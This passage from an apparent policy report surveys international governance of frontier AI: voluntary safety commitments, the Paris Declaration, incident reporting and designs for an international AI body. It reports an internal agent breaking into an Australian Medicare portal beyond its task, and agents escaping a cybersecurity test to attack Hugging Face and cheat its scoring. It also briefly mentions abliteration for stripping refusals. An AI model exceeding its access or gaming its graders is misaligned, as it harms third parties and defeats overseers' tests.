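| Reviewers with access to models | Public institutes and private evaluators that work by agreement with developers | A right of access that a developer cannot withdraw | Legislators, or large public buyers through their contracts |
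| Markets that punish a bad rating | Public safety rankings of companies and models | Businesses that must or want to react to them | Cloud and chip suppliers, insurers |
| Standards that buyers or courts adopt | Companies' own safety frameworks, which laws now refer to | Wording precise enough to prove a breach | Procurement agencies, legislators, standards bodies |

### The Seoul commitments

The best evidence on how companies treat a voluntary AI standard comes from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that the commitments set three outcomes for companies to achieve: managing severe risks, accepting accountability for doing so, and letting outsiders see how they do it.

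Sixteen companies agreed at the summit and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The most demanding promise, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes, was not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not keep the model's risks below thresholds set in advance. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework explaining its thresholds and procedures before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

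By November 2025, 12 of the 20 had done so. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, identifies the rest:

| Result | Number | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | 12 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower | 2 | IBM, Samsung |
| Published none | 6 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

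None of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI) had published a framework, but some companies from the United States, France and the United Arab Emirates had not published one either.

It is harder to say how many frameworks exist because of the promise. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. But companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), so the deadline probably led some of them to act sooner. The EU was also preparing rules that would require such documents, which gave companies another reason to write one.

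The frameworks commit companies to little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the 12 documents against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere came last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The researchers also calculated the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice of its competitors on every criterion:

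| Area | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as audits and clear responsibilities | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies could therefore triple the median score by copying one another. The gap is widest in governance, where other industries already have practices to copy. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used phrases like "may consider" to keep discretion over important steps such as pausing development. Several measured their risks relative to those of competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, the others could follow without breaking their own policies.

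These grades apply to documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit, and took their criteria from a scheme that some of them had helped to write. A company with a different approach to risk would score badly on these criteria even if its approach worked.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept eight promises made to the American government in 2023. OpenAI got the highest score, 83.3 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. On protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. But the researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, and companies have good reasons to keep their security measures secret.

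Companies can also rewrite a voluntary framework at any time. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's framework between February and May 2026, and a fifth after that. Some revisions may have been improvements, but Stelling and colleagues found that commitments in the industry had sometimes weakened. They also found that outsiders struggle to tell a sensible correction from a weakened commitment without a log of changes and the reasons for them.

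The trend continued in 2026. In July, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. It was probably describing the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published that week. According to Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026), the seven experts who graded nine companies for the index found reversals on "red lines" and on bans on military use.

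### The Hiroshima code

In October 2023, the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, after a series of talks known as the Hiroshima process. The code lists 11 actions, such as testing models before release, reporting on their limits and investing in security. In February 2025, the OECD opened a reporting framework under the code. Companies fill in a questionnaire about their own practices, and the OECD publishes the answers.

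The first round in 2025 brought 20 reports. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, as did large Japanese companies such as NTT and Fujitsu and some small firms that do not build frontier models. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers did not take part. Japan led the process as chair of the G7, which may explain the strong Japanese response.

A common questionnaire makes companies easier to compare, and a company that publishes a false answer takes some legal risk. But the process lacks most of what gives an FATF evaluation its force. No assessors visit, the OECD awards no grades, and a company that ignores the questionnaire faces no consequences. The framework therefore records only what cooperative companies are willing to say about themselves, and it leaves out what a reviewer would most want to examine.

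### Regulators with power over developers

The American government has influenced an AI model's release without a treaty or a new law. At the government's request, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" so that officials could assess it, then released it to the public on 9 July 2026. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of their abilities in cyberattacks. *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, describes both cases (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

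Such a request can work quickly because the companies operate in the United States and want good relations with its government. It also depends on the priorities of the officials who make it. An intergovernmental body could offer these officials a common test, but nothing obliges them to use it or to share the results with other countries.

The EU and California have turned the companies' promises into legal duties. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage severe risks. Developers can show that they do so by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

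Legislators did much the same with the OECD's definition of an AI system. But the Californian law gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because they can be fined for breaking their own, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A precise international standard would help, because companies would no longer write the rules that officials judge them by.

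No body yet brings the relevant regulators together as the Basel Committee does bank supervisors. The EU's AI Office belongs to the network of testing institutes and has powers over companies. But the network's American member cannot make binding rules, and China, which regulates its own developers closely, is not a member.

### Reviewers and ratings

Outside reviewers have found real differences between AI systems. In December 2026, a new tracker of safety risks showed large gaps in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models, which anyone can download, doing worst (Whitehead, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, which ranks companies twice a year, placed Anthropic first in July but found that the industry as a whole fell short on "existential" threats (AFP, *Global AI industry falls short on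 safety, think tank warns*, 2026).

A tracker can test a model that is already on sale, but not see unreleased models, the company's internal incidents or the version that staff use without the normal safeguards. Some developers give chosen evaluators more access, under contracts that the developers negotiate. FATF assessors, by contrast, can question banks without officials in the room. Legislators could create a similar right of access to AI companies, or a government could make access a condition of buying their products.

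Ratings also need someone to act on them, as banks do with the FATF's grey list. There is little sign that customers leave an AI company with a poor safety grade. Two kinds of business could change this:

- Cloud suppliers. Most developers rent computing power from a few large companies, which could require a safety review before a big training run. However, Microsoft, Google and Amazon also build their own models, and all three have invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. They would be judging their partners and competitors, and a supplier with strict rules could lose business to one without them.
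- Insurers. Suppose that a company faces a 1 per cent chance each year of a $50 million claim caused by its AI system. The expected loss is $500,000. If passing an international review showed that the chance was only half as high, the insurer could cut the premium by up to $250,000, which would pay for a thorough review.

The insurance example applies to accidents that happen often enough for insurers to estimate their frequency. Nobody has the data to do this for an AI catastrophe, and the losses could exceed everything the insurer and the developer own. Insurance may therefore do more to encourage good practice among businesses that use AI than to restrain the companies developing the most advanced systems.

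### Buyers and courts

Public buyers could act sooner than insurers because they do not need to estimate how likely losses are. If several governments agreed to buy only models that had passed the same tests, a developer that refused the tests would lose all of those customers. The governments would have to accept in advance that they might go without the best model, which is hard for a ministry that sees its rivals using it.

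A standard can gain influence through the courts even if no law mentions it. A judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care will often look at what others in the industry do. In October 2026 eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. That case relies on consumer protection law, but a respected standard on testing or incident reporting would give courts a benchmark in other cases. It would also protect a company that met the standard and still caused harm, so large developers would have a strong interest in writing it themselves.

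### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. The result was a declaration on the safety of frontier models. The French presidency published it as Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government's version, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists the signatories:

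- Nine governments: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone.
- Nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including Japan's Sakana AI. The main absentees are the same on either count. The United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. China, Google and Meta also did not sign, and neither list includes xAI or a Chinese developer. Several companies that did sign work on image or video tools rather than frontier models. Hugging Face is a more useful signatory than its size suggests, because it runs the main website for downloading open models.

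The declaration covers five practical subjects, and each pledge leaves important points open:

| Subject | Pledge | What the text leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A common framework, with non-sensitive findings published in a standard format | Which tests to use and what result should stop a release |
| Outside evaluators | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate" | Who decides when it is appropriate |
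| Shutdown | Developers build ways to stop models within their control, including during training and internal use | When to use them and who may order it |
| Incidents | Signatories recognise the value of common categories and timely sharing | What counts as serious, the deadline and who receives the report |
| Whistleblowers | Governments offer safe, confidential channels | Whether a channel in one country protects an employee in another |

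The signatories agreed to less on incidents than on shutdown mechanisms. Developers "commit" to shutdown mechanisms, but on incidents everyone only recognises the value of doing more and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Making tests comparable is a coordination problem, but incident reporting is a cooperation problem, because a company that reports an embarrassing incident suffers the damage itself while most of the benefit goes to others.

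The signatories also promised strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This adds little to the law where national rules are already demanding, and requires nothing where there are none. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The text also creates no secretariat and sets no date for checking progress. In a year's time it will be harder to tell who has kept the Paris promises than it was with the Seoul commitments, which at least had a deadline for publishing frameworks.

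Still, the shutdown pledge covers training and internal use, while many AI rules apply only once a product goes on sale. An incident in Australia a few months earlier had shown why the stage before sale matters.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was using an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

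Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament:

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's first email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity officials | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
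| Total | 19 June to 19 September | 92 |

OpenAI sent the email at 2.42 am to an address where the public can report security problems. Nobody at the agency noticed it until the following afternoon, and staff took until 15 September to confirm the weakness in the portal.

Suppose a rule had required OpenAI to notify a designated government office within 72 hours of finding the breach, the period EU law allows for reporting breaches of personal data. If OpenAI found the breach on 12 August, the government would have known by 15 August, after 57 days instead of 92. The rule would have removed most of the second delay and probably all of the third.

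A reporting standard would not have shortened the first and longest delay, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. OpenAI found the breach while looking back through billions of agent runs. To speed up detection, a standard would also have to require developers to monitor their agents and check the records promptly. Slow detection can make cheating worthwhile, but here it did harm without any cheating, because the weakness in the portal stayed open all summer.

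The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures were designed for malicious attacks, not this kind of incident. The review recommended that ministers "consider" mandatory reports with deadlines. The government went further with a plan to make reporting mandatory, which Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reported on 10 November. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the plan includes "significant penalties". Legislation is due in 2027.

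National law can solve only part of the problem. In the Medicare breach, the developer was in one country and the victim in another, and the next agent may break into a system in a country with no AI regulator and little leverage over OpenAI. The breach also shows that who is notified matters as much as how quickly. An international standard could require companies to notify both their home government and the affected one, using the same form and the same definition of a serious incident.

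Most countries could not use such a report well today. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The conference is Chinese-led, but experts from Cambridge and SaferAI contributed to the report alongside Alibaba, Huawei and MiniMax. Its call for common ways to report incidents and verify safety commitments suggests that specialists from both sides could agree on more than their governments have signed. In October 2026, the new Super Intelligence Force in the United States assigned one of its officials to set up incident reporting, according to Hashim and Irwin. If two or three large countries design their reporting forms separately, companies will have to meet several sets of rules, and governments will find it harder to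 compare cases.

### Years for a standard, months for a model

Intergovernmental standards usually take much longer to write than AI companies take to replace their products:

| Process | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Basel II, from first draft to final text | June 1999 to June 2004 | 5 years |
| Basel II, from final text to final American rule | June 2004 to December 2007 | 3.5 years |
| Final Basel III package, still without a final American rule | December 2017 to December 2026 | 9 years so far |
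| ICAO's flight-tracking standard, from the accident to adoption | March 2014 to November 2015 | 20 months |
| From OpenAI's GPT-5 to its GPT-5.6 | August 2025 to July 2026 | 11 months |
| Anthropic's safety framework, from version 3.0 to 3.3 | February to May 2026 | 3 months |

If governments had started negotiating an AI standard when GPT-5 came out and worked at the pace of Basel II, they would finish in August 2030, and the American rule implementing it would follow in early 2034. Any list of dangerous capabilities in the first draft would by then be many model generations out of date.

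A duty to report a serious incident within three days, to let evaluators in before release or to keep a working shutdown mechanism applies to any model, but a new model can make test questions and capability thresholds useless in months. ICAO could adopt a standard within two years of an accident partly because it already had technical experts and a fixed procedure. A body that had to create both after an AI disaster would take much longer.

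Revising a good rule quickly can also weaken it, as Anthropic's successive versions suggest. A standard that changes every few months is hard for courts to cite and for outsiders to check. The parts of a system that change slowly give companies something stable to comply with, provided those parts leave out the technical details.

### Few developers, but strong reasons to refuse

The small number of frontier developers should make a voluntary standard easier to run. The FATF deals with about 200 jurisdictions and huge numbers of banks, whereas a reviewer of frontier AI could visit every important company in a year. Each developer can also see fairly quickly what the others release.

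The supply of hardware is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips for training frontier models, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines needed to print them. Governments can also count chips and data centres more easily than they can inspect algorithms. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and found that several treat chips as the equivalent of the uranium and plutonium that a bomb requires.

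But a few American allies control chips, and the United States already uses that control to slow China down. A standard that relied on it would look to Beijing like a way to preserve an American lead. The Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international authority would have controlled nuclear materials, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Works in Hatz's review also contain the complaint that a club of advanced states would deepen the divide between countries with the technology and countries without it.

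AI's military value makes the problem worse. A government that expects AI to decide a future war will not let foreign inspectors study its best models, and it may not want its own companies to explain how the armed forces use them. Even a developer can lose track of how its system is used, and a voluntary body has no way to find out what the developer cannot. Krishan recounts that when journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's system had helped to target a strike in Iran, he said he did not know how it had been used.

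Secrecy also limits cooperation on safety. One study in Hatz's review compared American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. It found that sharing more complex technology required each side to reveal more about its own systems and to have more trust. If the same holds for AI, an incident hotline should be much easier to agree on than joint testing of the most capable models. There is also reason for hope, because the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons once each was vulnerable to the other and both gained from keeping the number of nuclear-armed states small.

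Downloadable weights are a different kind of obstacle because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, whereas a regulator can ground an aircraft type and a developer can switch off a model on its own servers. Users can also remove a model's safeguards by abliteration, which edits the weights so that the model stops refusing harmful requests. The Paris signatories acknowledged this risk without agreeing what to do about it, and their shutdown pledge covers only operations within a developer's control. The largest open models still need expensive hardware, which many users rent from cloud companies that could apply some rules, but this check doesn't apply to smaller models because they can run on users' own machines.

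These obstacles affect some tasks more than others. Common tests, a reporting deadline and a list of contact points do not require any government to give up a military advantage, and they are useful even if some developers stay out. A limit on capabilities is much harder because it could fail if a single well-resourced state or company ignored it, and a developer that released its model's weights could make the breach permanent before anyone had time to respond.

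## Proposed designs for an advanced AI body

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Norway and Finland launched a joint appeal. In the text, which appears in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders make three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
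- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

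The request for an institution is cautious, since exploring an idea commits nobody to it. The phrase "enable verification" could mean anything from publishing test methods to sending inspectors into data centres. The leaders also did not specify which capabilities would count or who would decide that a model had crossed a threshold. This vagueness allowed governments with quite different plans to sign.

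The Call came two months after OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, which found that about 1,200 agents joined a message channel they were not supposed to have. About 700 took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat it. Since the harm occurred during testing, a duty to test models before release would not have prevented it. Any international standard would also have to cover how companies contain models during testing.

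### Signatories and absentees

| Date in 2026 | Supporters | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | 20 countries and the President of the European Commission | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India |
| 22 September | 21 countries and the Commission President | The same |
| 25 September | 26 countries and the Commission President | United States, China, Britain, Italy, Poland |

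The first list has 22 names because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. It includes the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the count for 22 September, and Perspektif reports that France joined a day later. The Commission President's signature does not commit each EU country, so Italy and Poland could stay out.

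Kazakhstan signed the Call two months after signing the founding agreement of WAICO, the Chinese-led organisation, so a government can support both. But the companies with the most capable models are in the United States and China, and neither government signed the Call.

*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, Wall Street Journal, 2026) describes how the group formed. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Canada's Mark Carney, who agreed within ten minutes. Carney has proposed his own global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators without a treaty and was chaired by Carney from 2011 to 2018.

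### Reactions at the UN and afterwards

President Donald Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that his government would not accept any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI and wanted to encourage the technology, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). In the same debate, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks, with independent oversight.

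France, which held the Security Council presidency that month, called a high-level meeting on AI for the following day. The Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and secure channels for sharing new vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed systems for evaluation and verification, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

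The five permanent members of the Council took different positions, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the meeting:

| Country | Position on 23 September |
|---|---|
| France | States should write rules together within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI |
| United States | Rapid progress at the frontier is no reason to pause |
| China | Countries should cooperate and give equal weight to development and security |
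| Russia | Each state should decide on its own controls, and talks should take place between governments and by consensus |
| Britain | Governments must ensure that AI is safe, that companies are transparent and that countries are better prepared for accidents |

The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. It is hard to tell how firm this position is, because China risks little by taking it while the United States refuses such oversight.

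The heads of the leading American developers propose a different body. In July 2026 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that all three want independent testing and a body led by the United States, though they disagree about the US government's role. Such a body would have good access to the American companies but would probably not attract China. A UN institution might attract China but not the current American government.

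British prime minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20, according to Stanciuc. The G20 is one of the few forums that include both the United States and China, and at least six of its member countries had joined the Call by 25 September. But the G20 works by consensus, so Britain would need the consent of a government that has just rejected global control. An agreement on incident reports or common tests seems more realistic than a new institution.

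The supporters of the Call have continued in smaller groups. In the Paris Declaration, which followed on 9 November, the signatories acknowledged that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, but they did not create a body to share the work (Government.nl). Three days later, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to exchange methods for testing AI and to look for ways their international initiatives could support each other. Their agreement creates no legal obligations (Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Norway will also make frontier AI safety its main subject when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027 (Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026)).

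### Five designs compared

Researchers and companies had worked out more detailed designs well before the Call. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a governance organisation that would set standards and help states apply them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organisation that would certify countries. In May 2023, the leaders of OpenAI suggested an agency like the IAEA. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) sets out a conditional treaty. A proposal from Oxford would combine a council of 40 states with a committee of experts.

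| Design | Members | Powers | Source of leverage | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance organisation | Open to many states, but needs those with frontier developers | Recommend, assist and possibly monitor | Technical help and the wish to meet a respected standard | Leading states need neither |
| International AI Organisation | States that accept certification | Set minimum standards and certify each country's oversight | Access to markets and chips | Works only if large economies join early |
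| Agency on the IAEA model | Almost all states, with a smaller board | Inspect and audit | Legal duties and the threat of referral to the Security Council | The states that most need inspection can refuse it or veto a penalty |
| Conditional treaty | The United States, China and other states able to train frontier models | Audit large projects and pause dangerous ones | Each party's restraint depends on that of the others | Parties must agree when the danger is real |
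| Oxford council and committee | 40 states and a group of experts | Combine technical advice with political decisions | Credible findings and broad support | The council can ignore the experts |

### The governance organisation

Ho and colleagues start from what existing bodies do and ask which of those functions AI needs. They discuss four possible bodies. One would develop safety standards, help governments put them into law and perhaps check whether governments have done so. The other three would respectively build scientific consensus, spread access to AI and bring researchers together to work on safety.

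Critics could object that such an organisation would be too slow to keep up with new models. To address this, governments could vote on the stable rules, such as a duty to report incidents, and let a technical committee change the test questions without a new vote.

Getting countries to participate is harder. Many countries adopt FATF standards because their banks would suffer otherwise, and poorer countries may welcome technical help, but the United States and China do not need help to regulate AI. Ho and colleagues recognise this problem and consider trade measures as an additional incentive. With those measures, the organisation would closely resemble the one Trager and colleagues propose.

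### Certification and trade

The International AI Organisation would judge countries rather than companies. It would work as follows:

1. Member states agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
2. Each government applies them to its own developers, for example through licences.
3. The organisation examines whether the country's laws and regulators meet the standards, and certifies the country if they do.
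4. Certified countries stop importing goods whose production involved AI from countries without a certificate. They can also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

ICAO audits aviation authorities in a similar way and leaves governments to decide which airlines may land. The plan would not require international staff to enter company laboratories, so it is easier to accept than inspections.

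The trade measures put more pressure on a country to join when existing members buy more of its exports. Suppose a country exports $100 billion a year in goods and services made with AI, and gains $20 billion a year by ignoring the standards. If certified countries buy 60 per cent of these exports, staying outside could cost it $60 billion a year. If they buy only 15 per cent, the cost is at most $15 billion, and the country does better outside. In this example, certified countries must buy more than a fifth of the exports before the threat works. A group without the United States, the EU or China would struggle to reach that share in many industries.

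There are three main objections:

- Nearly every product may soon involve AI, so customs officers could not trace it. Certified countries could start with AI services and chips, where the supplier is known, but this would make the penalty smaller.
- The import ban might break WTO rules. A precedent suggests that careful drafting could solve this. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's appeal tribunal found that it had applied the ban unfairly, but in 2001 accepted a more flexible version.
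- The plan leaves out military AI, so a government could move its most dangerous work into a military programme. Trager and colleagues chose this limit because states would hardly accept certification of their armed forces. The Chicago Convention also excludes military aircraft, and it still made civil aviation safer. The comparison is imperfect, because a fighter jet does not turn into an airliner, while the same AI model can serve both an army and a bank.

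### An agency with inspectors

OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority for projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies use a model. Guterres said in June 2023 that he would favour an agency inspired by the IAEA if member states wanted one.

The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a state could make a bomb, and it designs its inspections to detect whether that much has gone missing. Nobody has found a similar quantity to measure for AI. A copied model has no mass, and a developer may not know what its model can do until months after training. Supporters of an IAEA-style body for AI reply that inspectors could count chips and examine the records of large data centres, which are hard to hide. This would work best for large training runs and badly for models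 that already circulate on the internet.

An AI agency would also differ from the IAEA in which states it most needed to inspect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept safeguards, although each has volunteered some civilian sites. An AI agency would have to inspect the leading states first, because the main risks come from their companies. If those states obtained the same exemption, inspectors would spend their time in countries with no frontier developers.

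The strongest reply is that the IAEA did not begin with its present powers. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. In 1997 the agency's Board approved a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, and most states have since accepted it. So a weak agency can grow stronger after a shock, although these new powers applied mainly to states that had already given up nuclear weapons.

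### The conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals for agreements on AI safety and combined elements of them into one plan. A treaty would set a threshold of computing power above which developers would have to accept audits of their models, information security and internal governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

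Governments that doubt the danger could accept a treaty that pauses development only if auditors order it more easily than an immediate halt. Suppose a pause would cost a country $200 billion and its government sees only a 5 per cent chance that auditors will ever order one. The expected cost of signing is $10 billion, compared with $200 billion for a treaty that stops development at once. A government more worried about AI would also gain, because it would have a procedure ready if the danger became clear.

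However, both governments can sign only because they expect different outcomes. When a test gives an unclear result, the sceptical government will call it harmless and the worried one will demand a pause. The parties would therefore have to agree in advance on the tests and on the results that trigger a pause. They might still dispute whether a test was valid, but that is a narrower argument than one about AI risk as a whole.

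Computing power is also an unreliable measure of capability. If audits were required above 10²⁶ operations, and better training methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year, the threshold would soon be outdated. After two years, a developer could reach the same capability with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, a ninth of the threshold, and would not have to be audited. Lowering the threshold regularly would help, but it would also require audits of more developers, including universities and small companies.

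The treaty would also need institutions that do not yet exist in the right form. China, for example, is not part of the existing network of testing institutes. American and Chinese offices would each have to be willing to pause a company from their own country on evidence from foreign colleagues. The treaty's supporters can answer that each side would also gain the right to question the other's projects. The treaty's leverage comes from this exchange, which fails if either side can hide a large project for long.

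### A council of 40 states and an expert committee

The Oxford proposal separates technical judgement from political consent, so experts can examine the evidence without defending a government's position. Governments have the authority to act on that evidence. A council of 40 would be small enough to negotiate, though larger than the IAEA's 35-seat Board and ICAO's 36-seat Council.

A 40-seat council would leave 153 UN members without a seat. Elections and regional quotas would give those states some influence over the council's composition, and they could comment on drafts, as all ICAO members do.

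Governments might also ignore inconvenient advice. The founders could reduce this risk by requiring the committee to publish its findings, or by letting a technical recommendation take effect unless two-thirds of the council rejected it. Rejection would take 27 votes on a council of 40. This rule would give unelected committee members a lot of power, so states would probably accept it for test methods but refuse it for limits on capabilities.

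Like the UN's scientific panel, the committee would depend on companies for much of its evidence. Without the right to examine unreleased models, its experts could give the council only an informed guess about the systems that matter most.

### Building models instead of rules

Some researchers think countries without frontier developers should build their own capacity before they bargain over rules. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), also from Oxford, argues that middle powers, which it calls "bridge powers", could produce competitive frontier models by pooling their computing power and talent. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the available talent because it includes people who left for American companies and may not want to return.

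A joint developer would give its members experience of frontier models and something to offer in negotiations. President Emmanuel Macron made a related argument at the General Assembly when he urged countries to develop their own ability to audit models. One objection is that another developer would add to the AI race. Its founders could respond by accepting outside audits from the start, but this would be a burden that their competitors avoid, and the *Blueprint* already predicts that they would need much more investment to keep up.

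### A voting rule with reserved seats

Most of these bodies would need a council, and its voting rule would determine whose consent a standard needs. For example, a council could have 21 seats and reserve seven for leading AI states, as the IAEA reserves seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. A standard could then require 14 votes, including at least four from the leading states.

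Any eight members can block a standard, because only 13 votes remain without them. Seven opponents are too few if the 14 supporters include at least four leading states. Any four leading states can also block a standard, because only three leading states are then left to vote for it, and it fails even if all 14 other members support it.

The table shows how the requirement for four leading states changes the result:

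| Leading states in favour | Other members in favour | Total | Result with the requirement | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 14 | Adopted | Adopted |
| 7 | 6 | 13 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 4 | 10 | 14 | Adopted | Adopted |
| 3 | 14 | 17 | Rejected | Adopted |
| 0 | 14 | 14 | Rejected | Adopted |

Without the requirement, any eight members could still block a standard, but four leading states would need four allies to do so. Even all seven leading states together would be one vote short, so the other 14 members could adopt a standard that all seven opposed. The leading states would probably ignore such a standard.

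One way to measure a seat's influence is to count the possible combinations of votes in which that member's vote changes the result. With the requirement, there are 80,900 such combinations for a leading state and 65,780 for any other member, so a leading state has about 23 per cent more influence. Without it, there are 77,520 for every member. The calculation treats all combinations as equally likely. In practice, the leading states might vote together, which would make the requirement more important than it is in this calculation.

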